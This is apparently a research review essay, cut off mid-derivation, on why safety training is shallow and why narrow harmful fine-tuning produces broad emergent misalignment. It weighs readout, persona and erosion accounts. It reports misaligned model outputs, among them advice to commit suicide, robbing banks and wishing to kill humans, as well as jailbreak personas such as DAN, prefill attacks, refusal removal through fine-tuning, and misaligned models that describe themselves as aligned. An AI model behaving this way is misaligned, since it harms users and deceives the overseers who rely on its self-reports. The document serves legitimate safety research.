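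These results concern representational depth, not the token-position depth that Qi and colleagues measured using per-token divergence. Safety training can be deep or shallow in either sense, in any combination. Suppose developers want a model to refuse requests about poisons, including a newly discovered one that was absent from the pretraining text.

| | What the states encode stays the same | What the states encode changes |
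|---|---|---|
| **Only the opening of the reply changes** | The model learns to open with a refusal when a request concerns a poison it can already recognise. | The model learns to recognise the new poison, but this affects only its first words. |
| **The whole reply changes** | The model learns to break off at any point in an answer about a poison it can already recognise. | The model learns to recognise the new poison and to break off at any point. |

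On the evidence so far, ordinary safety training is closest to the top left cell. Training on recovery examples, as Qi and colleagues did, plausibly moves a model to the bottom left, because it teaches the model a new way to use its existing ability to recognise harmful requests.

A model can refuse late in a reply without further training or a new representation. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' replies with long stretches of a harmful answer. After 500 such tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in 0.4% of cases on one standard set of harmful requests. Inserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply raised the refusal rate to 90.8%. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the inserted tokens flagged every case, and on other models such probes remained reliable up to 2,500 tokens into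 a reply. Probes on ordinary reply tokens did much worse. Information about harm is therefore still available far into a reply, but it is easy to read and affects behaviour mainly at the tokens where safety training taught the model to decide whether to refuse.

The signal also survives fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps on Alpaca, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful replies when the supplied opening was 100 tokens long. A version of Gemma trained on recovery examples, by contrast, fell from 90% refusals at that depth to 10% after 50 steps. The probe result is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that the loss was greatest at a template token. They also found that the ranking survived there, and a template token in the middle of a harmful answer follows much more evidence of harm than one at the end of a short request. The 99% is the success rate of an added classifier that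 halts the reply, so it does not mean that the fine-tuned model would refuse unaided.

### Where the connection breaks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe refusal as a routing problem, in which the model must send its representation of harm to a refusal rather than a helpful answer. They first further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 refusals, which reduced its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised that rate to 59.6%.

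To see what happened in between, they used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the states of earlier layers to show which words those states make most likely. The refusal signal had survived fine-tuning. The scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher.

Guo and colleagues also replaced states in the fine-tuned model with those of the aligned model at the position where the reply begins. Replacing the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin between refusal and compliance words. They take this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause of the change. This evidence is weak because the state after the last layer directly determines the first word, so replacing it would restore almost the whole margin wherever in the network the damage arose.

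Their other argument for the late layers is geometric. For each part of the network they computed the matrix

F = (1/N) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ,

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of the desired refusal to request i. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how strongly the most sensitive change to the weights would affect refusals. After the 100 examples it rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output weights, against 1.2-fold for a control task of science questions. This shows that refusals became more fragile there, but perhaps as a result of the damage. Gradients grow as the desired words become less likely, so some increase would follow from any loss of refusals.

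Other evidence suggests that the change is not purely late. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues studied, the loss was visible by half the network's depth. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that early layers were involved in a different task, judging whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers often did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little drop in performance at the tokens of the text but a large drop at the last token before the answer.

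Laubrock then built hybrids from the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of another. In one 32-layer model, replacing the base version's first eight layers with those of the post-trained version was enough to abolish its ability to answer correctly. Yet from the middle of the network onwards, exchanging states between versions transferred most or all of the difference when done at the tokens after the text, but almost none when done at the text's own tokens. A change in readout can thus appear at late token positions and still depend on weights in early layers. Because the models were judging authorship, these results support the readout account only by analogy. The change can also be an improvement, since post-training made several models better at answering whether negated statements were true.

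*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supports a separation between recognising harm and producing it. The researchers searched for weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero sharply reduced harmful output, even under attacks that suppress refusals. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Recognition can therefore persist when a model loses much of its capacity to comply, as well as when it stops refusing, as Cao and colleagues found.

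### The readout account and its gaps

On the readout account, a model learns in pretraining to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Safety training connects that representation to a refusal at the start of the reply. Fine-tuning weakens the connection, or strengthens a competing tendency to comply, and leaves the representation largely in place. This explains why a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to remove refusals, since they need to change only how the model uses the representation.

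It also explains why a few examples can restore refusals. Guo and colleagues brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. But this does not show that the original connection between recognition and refusal survived, because a model might build a new one just as quickly from the same representation. They also found that starting the model's answer with a refusal cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. This is even weaker evidence that the connection survived, since Qi and colleagues saw a similar fall in base models, which had no safety training to recover.

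The account does not explain why some harmless data breaks the connection and other data does not. Alpaca weakened refusal in all seven of the main models that Cao and colleagues trained with LoRA, while GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B. Training examples whose gradients conflict with safety training do more damage, but most of the damage occurs even when there is little conflict. When Guo and colleagues used the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, harmful answers from the standard Llama model still rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A plausible reason for the difference between the datasets is that Alpaca teaches the model to begin a helpful answer to almost any instruction, while mathematics problems teach a narrower kind of opening. This would not explain the exception in OLMo-2-13B.

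Emergent misalignment is harder for this account to explain. A weaker connection between recognising harm and refusing would explain why a model helps a user who asks about robbing a bank, but not why it praises Nazis when asked about dinner guests, since that question contains no harmful request to refuse. Fine-tuning would also have to change what the model says when nobody has asked for harmful content. When Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights before narrow harmful fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment elsewhere, so this further change may have its own basis in the weights.

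Cao and colleagues also did not test whether recognition survives narrow harmful training, since all their data was harmless. Self-reports suggest that some of it does. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that versions of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training realigned them. In the smaller versions, though, the self-descriptions improved more than the behaviour did. If a model can still label its own conduct as harmful, lost recognition is a poor explanation for that conduct, and the cause must lie in whatever determines the kind of answer the model gives.

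## Bad advice in one field and the persona features of GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for that cause inside GPT-4o, and their results are the main evidence for the persona account. They first showed that emergent misalignment does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One user asks about nosebleeds after visits to the sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand to thin the blood.

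The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. Ten of these concern health, so the test was partly related to the training of the models given health advice, but unrelated to that of most of the others. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. This standard is stricter than Betley and colleagues', and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

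Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. That may partly reflect the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often replied with absurd jokes, which the grader excluded as incoherent. Mixing in correct answers weakened the effect. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, three quarters had to be wrong.

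### Models that never learned to refuse

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, whose developers had removed refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every request. This model scored 7% for misalignment before any further training. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Most of the rest were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

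After fine-tuning on wrong advice, this model became about as misaligned as the safety-trained one, and across the whole range of questions. Its 7% starting score does not explain that result, because the original failures were confined to a few areas. Fine-tuning it on ordinary human-written data raised its score to as much as three times the starting level, but the bad answers stayed mostly in those areas.

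This model had no refusal training, so losing refusals can't be the general cause of emergent misalignment. But it had learned to act as a helpful assistant, and training on bad advice might still weaken some other part of its post-training.

### Misalignment from a reward signal

The researchers produced the wrong answers in these experiments by telling a model to be wrong, so the answers might carry traces of a careless or hostile writer, such as a certain tone. A model trained on thousands of these answers might simply copy that writer.

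Reinforcement learning removes this source. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and a helpful-only version of it, with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Both versions scored 0% for misalignment at the start and became misaligned in several fields.

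A score for an answer about brakes contains no information about how to answer a question on gender roles or world government. If rewarding bad answers about brakes also changes the answers to those questions, the link must come from the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training draws on a representation the model already has. The use of reinforcement learning supports this explanation, because it strengthens only what a model already produces at least occasionally.

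The argument has limits, because thousands of scores together carry a fair amount of information, and a grader that rewards inaccuracy may also favour recklessness. The training also made answers less coherent, so the researchers reported the last version of each model that stayed within set limits on incoherence. The safety-trained o3-mini never learned to give consistently wrong health advice, and that run produced no misalignment.

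Helpful-only models became more misaligned than safety-trained ones under reinforcement learning, although safety training had made little difference in supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. A safety-trained model rarely writes the kind of answer the grader rewards, so it has fewer chances to learn from one. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the bad answers, so it matters less how rarely the model would write them itself.

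The chains of thought gave a first hint of what the models had learned. The original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for wrong answers more often mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" and "DAN", a character from well-known prompts that tell a chatbot to ignore its rules.

### Finding the features that changed

To look inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of parts. It approximates the state h at a token as

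h ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i,

where b is a constant, each d_i is a fixed direction and a_i is how strongly that direction is active. The autoencoder had 2.1 million directions, called features, but could use only 64 at each token. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for something a person can recognise. The researchers trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text, so its features describe what that model represented before post-training.

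They then compared GPT-4o before and after each harmful fine-tuning.

1. They ran both versions on the 44 test prompts and calculated how much the average activation a_i of each feature had risen.
2. They ranked the features by that rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features by adding a multiple of d_i to the state at every token. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the largest multiple that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.
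4. They kept the ten most effective features, subtracted them in the misaligned models to see whether misalignment fell, and examined the texts that activated them most.

The most effective feature ranked tenth by rise in activation. In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. One example in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is a transcript of German airmen laughing about their attacks on English towns. In chatbot conversations, the feature activates on prompts that tell the assistant to play a character without rules. It separated these prompts from other jailbreak attempts with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm, including mock advice.

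Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Its response to a question about its one wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's summary, almost no misalignment remained in the model trained on insecure code, but more remained in the model trained on bad legal advice.

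The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that can write villains presumably has some internal direction that makes its output villainous, and the researchers tried 1,000 candidates and kept those that worked best. The stronger evidence is that how much this feature rose perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets, and that subtracting the feature reduced misalignment.

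No single feature explains all of the misbehavior, though. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which a sarcasm feature did increase. Models trained on different fields also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. None of the models matched the pattern of misbehavior produced by any single feature.

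### Why training would strengthen a persona

According to the persona account, a model learns to represent many characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on wrong advice favors changes that make that advice more probable. Strengthening the features of a malicious or careless character has this effect across thousands of examples at once. The misalignment spreads because the same features also affect answers about money, power and whom to invite to dinner.

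A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability that its assistant is careful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A careful assistant gives wrong car advice 5% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each wrong answer in the training data then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so three wrong answers raise the probability of malice to about 91%.

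A third possibility is an assistant that is careful about everything except cars. It would also give wrong car advice half the time, so the training data fits it and the malicious character equally well. If the model initially gives this character a hundredth of the malicious one's probability, that ratio will be the same after 6,000 examples. The spread therefore depends on which characters pretraining made likely, as well as on the fine-tuning data.

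Wang and colleagues tested one step of this explanation. They added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and measured its loss on the fine-tuning data, without training the model. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Strengthening this feature is therefore one way to reduce the loss when training on wrong advice. The result doesn't show that training strengthens the feature rather than making some other change that would reduce the loss as much.

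The toy calculation also predicts that 6,000 wrong answers would push the probability of a malicious character close to 1, but Betley and colleagues' model still answered most questions acceptably. A gradual shift in the strength of several features fits better than a complete change of character. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

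Training on bad advice also weakens the features of the normal assistant. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation fell most after this training. The one that fell furthest responds to clear explanatory text and to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought every misaligned model below 1% misalignment with almost no incoherence. But many of the features that repaired misaligned models caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. Losing the helpful persona therefore seems to make misalignment easier without being enough to produce it.

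The persona account could also explain why about 200 harmless examples were enough to repair the insecure-code model, since they might only have had to reverse the same few shifts. Most of the change came within the first 140 examples (35 training steps of four examples each). At that point, 0.1% of the model's answers still counted as misaligned if it had been retrained on secure code, and 0.5% if it had been retrained on correct health advice.

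The repair was less complete on other measures. After 180 steps, some behaviours in a wider set of harmful behaviours were still above their original level. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original GPT-4o. A good score on the 44 prompts therefore does not rule out misalignment returning in other contexts.

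### Replication in open-weight models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models, using subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. Fine-tuning again strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and characters without rules, and weakened features related to refusal and the assistant's identity. The researchers selected 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of them caused misalignment when added. The table gives broad misalignment rates on the usual eight questions. The steering figures come from versions with at most 10% incoherent answers.

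| Model | Highest rate after fine-tuning | Highest rate from steering with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

The 62% figure is an outlier that comes from a feature that responds to attempts to put a chatbot into an "evil" mode, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. The steered model sometimes added that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical, so some of the effect may be open role-play. Steering is not harmful in general, since features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened most almost never caused coherent misalignment.

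Subtracting features could also bring misalignment close to 1%, but subtracting the ones that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it after fine-tuning. A feature that can make a model misbehave is therefore not always one that fine-tuning uses. This weakens any argument based on steering alone, including the one from the 62% result.

Some evidence also suggests that these directions come from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, a small but real increase over the roughly 1.1% for random directions. Removing a model's own direction roughly halved its misalignment, so a single direction leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.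 Nadaf instead proposes a persona subspace, a small set of directions.

If models learn villainous personas in pretraining, fine-tuning on texts about villains might bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about fictional villains and domination. They had a language model clean up these texts and present them as answers to user prompts. Fine-tuning on the results produced at most 4.6% misalignment, and a third of the answers from that run were incoherent. When a language model instead used the documents as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misalignment at the same learning rate.

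The content of the documents clearly matters, then, but it is not enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that answers written in an assistant's style do this efficiently. This refines the persona account, though they could not separate the effect of the format from that of machine-written phrasing. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained models on flawed human answers. The models gave misaligned replies mainly when they had also become incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

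### Damage to the ability to play characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning can change which character a model plays and also damage its ability to play characters at all. They had models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

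They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its answers also became less stable. After training on insecure code, ten answers from the same character to the same item spanned at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code and none in the original model. The insecure-code models did not score detectably lower on a test of general knowledge.

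Costa and Vicente also examined the internal states of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 different characters. If λ_i is the variance of those states along their i-th principal direction, the participation ratio

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

measures how many directions the variation effectively uses. It equals 4 if the variance is spread evenly over four directions and 1 if it all lies along one. Moving every character the same distance in a "dark" direction would leave the ratio unchanged. At the final layer, however, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original, about seven percentage points more than the change after secure code.

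"Collapse" is a strong word for this. Averaged over all layers, the difference from secure code was half a percentage point, and the comparison used only one training run of each kind. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced answer stability (the inverse of the typical spread among repeated answers) by 75% on average, but fine-tuning on secure code also reduced it by 60%, so most of the drop comes from fine-tuning in general. The average answers of different characters also moved further apart after insecure code, which doesn't suggest that the characters had merged.

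Costa and Vicente accept that this damage can occur alongside a change of persona, so most of their results refine the account. One result is harder to reconcile with it. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings when asked to play toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated nearly all moral values highly when they answered as themselves. At least on a questionnaire, these models did not resemble the villains the researchers had tested.

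### Misaligned models that describe themselves as aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether six harmful fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 32B would identify with a description of a misaligned AI system, as a model playing a consistent villain might. Each model was given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned system and asked which it resembled more.

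The models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned system every time, although they did not behave well. In ten attempts at each of 350 questions, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions and the security model to 97%.

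The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers from pairs. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The financial model picked out 99% of its very harmful answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern more weakly.

Self-reports can test the persona account only if some answers would count against it. A defender could reply that a deceitful character might claim to be aligned, but then both confession and denial would count as signs of a villain. Weckauff and colleagues explain such denials better by proposing that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model.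 This counts against a single coherent villain but is compatible with several partly independent persona features, which Wang and colleagues' own results also suggest.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found no general misalignment direction that transferred between misaligned models. According to Costa and Vicente, they also found that harmful answers varied with distance from the training data differently in models prompted to play an evil character than in fine-tuned models. This difference is the most direct evidence against the persona account, because a model that had simply become the evil character should misbehave on the same kinds of prompts as one playing it on request. The difference is compatible with the account if persona features vary independently and respond more strongly to prompts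 that resemble the training data. But then predicting how a model will behave requires knowing the dataset and the prompt, and the character alone explains much less.

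## Does misalignment mean the model returns to its pretrained behaviour?

The erosion account explains emergent misalignment without assuming that the model's character changes. If narrow fine-tuning wears alignment away, the base model's behaviour returns on every subject that alignment had covered, so the misalignment seems to have spread. Giordani tested this on three versions of one model: the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its developers' aligned version, and that aligned version fine-tuned on insecure code. If the account is right, the insecure-code model should resemble the base model.

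### Comparing the three models

In the original insecure-code experiment, a model that was free to wish for anything wrote that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. Giordani calculated the probability of this answer under the aligned, base and insecure-code models. The aligned model assigned it less and less probability as the text became more violent, while the other two assigned it much higher and similar probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the aligned model strongly favoured "help", while the base and insecure-code models spread their probability over many words, including "control" and "erase".

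Both comparisons use a single question and answer. Giordani also scored 400 examples from each of nine datasets, and those results weaken the case. The table gives the average log-probability of a whole answer for four of the datasets. Numbers closer to zero mean more probable answers.

| Text | Aligned model | Base model | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat answers | −235 | −171 | −165 |
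| Insecure code | −105 | −50 | −18 |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | −124 | −95 | −82 |
| True answers to factual questions | −77 | −43 | −34 |

The aligned model gives both harmful and harmless answers less probability than the base model does. The relative gap is larger for true answers than for harmful ones, and Giordani acknowledges that the harmful and harmless datasets show no significant difference. An aligned model probably has a narrow style of its own and gives low probability to most text by other writers, so the wish example does not show that a specifically harmful tendency has returned.

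Two details of these figures also count against a simple return to pretrained behaviour. In eight of the nine datasets, the insecure-code model overshot the base model, giving the text a higher probability than the base model did. In all nine, its uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, was closer to the aligned model's than to the base model's. On Alpaca, the entropy was 1.11 for the aligned model, 1.38 for the insecure-code model and 1.98 for the base model.

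Giordani next compared the insecure-code data with the teaching version, in which only the user's request differs. For 400 examples of each, Giordani computed the gradient for one set of weights in the aligned model's last attention module, subtracted the average gradient and compared the directions of the results. Gradients from the same dataset tended to point the same way, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani concludes that the two datasets change the model in different and possibly opposite directions.

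Subtracting the average can make this opposition look stronger than it is. Suppose the typical gradients of the two datasets are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are almost parallel. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposed. The comparison suggests that the user's stated purpose affects what the model learns from the same code, but the persona account predicts that too. Giordani calls the gradient results circumstantial.

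Giordani considers the evidence from the models' internal states the strongest. For each layer, Giordani subtracted the base model's average state on insecure code from the aligned model's to get the direction in which alignment had moved the model. Along this direction, the insecure-code model stayed close to the aligned model in the early layers but drifted towards the base model from about layer 30. It drifted similarly on harmless code and true answers, which Giordani takes as a sign that the erosion of alignment is general.

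However, this direction covers everything that post-training changed, including style and the habit of answering as an assistant, so many kinds of fine-tuning might move a model back along it. The missing comparison is with a model fine-tuned on secure code, which does not become broadly misaligned. If that model drifted just as far, the drift could not be the cause of misalignment.

The erosion hypothesis also has to explain why training on code affects answers about wishes and dinner guests. Giordani proposes that alignment uses the same internal directions for many subjects, so weakening one on code weakens it everywhere. In the last layer, the second most important direction of change on insecure code closely resembled the most important one on harmful chat answers. A shared direction could explain why the effect is so broad, but Giordani did not test this by removing or restoring that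 direction.

### Misalignment in models with little or no alignment to lose

The main objection to the erosion account is that supervised fine-tuning makes models without safety training just as misaligned as models with it. A defender can reply that, in the helpful-only GPT-4o, fine-tuning may have worn away the rest of the post-training instead.

If misalignment were only a return to pretrained behaviour, training on insecure code should not make a base model more misaligned, because a base model has never left that behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base model that Giordani used for comparison, some on insecure code and others on secure code. The copies answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside requests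 to write a small web application, where the answer would appear as text in the program. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike those trained on secure code. They also gave more misaligned answers than models that had been aligned before the same insecure-code training.

One weakness of the test is that a web application resembles the training data. Some models gave a harmless list of plans for ruling the world but included a command that deletes every file on the computer. To exclude such answers, Betley and colleagues raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something worse than insecure code. They still advise caution about the exact rates, because an answer such as a script that displays "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a misaligned statement.

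A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* thought the setting was too close to the training data to support a claim of emergent misalignment. The referee also suspected that the original effect came from "undoing RLHF", which is close to the erosion account, and asked for experiments that vary the amount of safety training. The secure-code control does not fully answer the objection about the setting, because a model that has learned to put harmful things into programs might also put harmful sentences there.

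Pretraining may itself teach a good deal of decent conduct, and harmful fine-tuning may weaken that too. A defender who argues this gives up the central claim, because the model would then be losing its pretrained behaviour instead of returning to it.

A more promising reply is that erosion is only part of the cause. Aligned models became less misaligned than base models in the web-application test, so alignment training seems to offer some protection, which can wear off. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Qwen model, the probabilities of misaligned options changed rapidly at first with both secure and insecure code. After about 40 steps, they kept rising with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. The early change could be general erosion, but the later difference must come from the content of the data.

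### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, had already proposed a general version of the erosion account. They use the term "elasticity" for the tendency of fine-tuned models to revert to their pretrained behaviour, and they derive it from data compression.

A language model can compress text, because a passage it gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. Training a model to predict a dataset is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that dataset. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so when its data consist of a huge collection and a small one, it saves the most space by fitting the huge one.

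Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on a large pretraining dataset D₁, then a small alignment dataset D₂, then an even smaller amount of new data. As the amount of new data grows, the model fits both earlier datasets less well, but its fit to the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor on the order of |D₁| / |D₂|. If the pretraining dataset were 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

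The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular distribution. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice developers fine-tune on the new data alone, after the other training. The theorem therefore applies to ordinary fine-tuning only by analogy.

Elasticity predicts that more strongly aligned models revert faster, because training has moved them further from their pretrained behaviour. To test this, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster, and the decline later levelled off. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models, and in versions of a small model pretrained on more text. However, the models with the most safe training ended up less safe than the others, which fits this account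 less well, because simply returning to the same pretrained behaviour would have left them equally safe.

In a separate test, Ji and colleagues compared moving a partly trained model back to an earlier stage with moving it forward to a later one. Training loss was lower for the backward move in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that models resist alignment.

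*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for elastic reversion during harmless fine-tuning. The researchers ranked the 15,000 instructions in the Dolly dataset by the size of the gradient each produced, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either 3,000 with large gradients or 3,000 with moderate ones. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 3.2% to 15.1% after training on the large-gradient instructions, but only to 4.9% after training on the moderate-gradient ones.

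Training on the large-gradient examples also moved the model closer to its pretrained version. The KL divergence from the pretrained version was 0.51, compared with 0.68 after training on the middling examples. The model was still much closer to the aligned version it started from, with a divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.06 after the middling examples. Large gradients came mainly from tasks with very short answers, which differ from the wordy style of an aligned model, so part of the movement towards the pretrained model may be a change of style.

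### A formula for lost refusals and emergent misalignment

Elasticity is a claim about where a model tends to go, and it leaves open how each training step moves it there. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the effect of a single step and apply the result to both phenomena. They start with an alignment score,

S = E_x [ Σ_{y : (x,y) ∈ A} π(y | x) ],

where the aligned set A contains every pair of prompt x and reply y that counts as aligned. S is the probability that the model's reply to a random prompt is aligned. If the prompts are harmful requests, 1 − S corresponds to harmful compliance. If they are open-ended questions, it corresponds roughly to the broad misalignment rate.

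For a small step of supervised fine-tuning with learning rate η, the score changes by approximately

ΔS = η · E [ Σ_m Σ_{y_<m} π(y_<m | x) · a(1 − a) · (F_rebound + F_drive) ].

The sums run over positions m in the reply and over every possible beginning y_<m. The prefix-probability weight π(y_<m | x) is the probability that the model writes that beginning, and a is the probability that a reply with that beginning turns out aligned.

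The factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the response is aligned, explains shallow alignment better than the prefix-probability weight does. It peaks at 0.25 when the two outcomes are equally likely and approaches zero once the opening makes one of them nearly certain, which agrees with Young's result on why safety training concentrates on the first words. Huang and colleagues connect the prefix-probability weight with shallow alignment because a short beginning is usually more probable than any particular long one. But the probabilities of all beginnings of a given length add up to 1, so the weight does not favour early positions overall.

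The two forces come from the way supervised fine-tuning works. Each step moves the model's predictions towards the training data and away from what the model currently predicts. Let P₊ be the model's next-token probabilities given that its reply will turn out aligned, and P₋ the same given that it will not. Then, summed over the positions of the training reply,

F_drive = (P₊ − P₋)ᵀ K p and F_rebound = −(P₊ − P₋)ᵀ K π,

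where p is the distribution of next tokens in the training data and π is the model's own prediction for the same text. The driving force is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model, and it usually works against whichever kind of reply the model currently favours.

The matrix K, called the kernel, measures how much an update on a training token shifts the model's raw scores for tokens in a tested reply. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative sizes of these shifts stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. Earlier experiments support this assumption for short fine-tuning of base models, but the researchers don't apply it to pretraining and are unsure whether it holds at industrial scale.

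### Why uniform refusals are easier to undo

The simplest case has replies of one token and an identity kernel, so that an update for one token affects only that token's score. The rebound force becomes

F_rebound = −a · C₊ + (1 − a) · C₋, with C₊ = Σ_i P₊(i)² and C₋ = Σ_i P₋(i)².

C₊ is the probability that two independently drawn aligned replies are identical. It measures how concentrated those replies are, and equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words. C₋ is the same measure for non-aligned replies.

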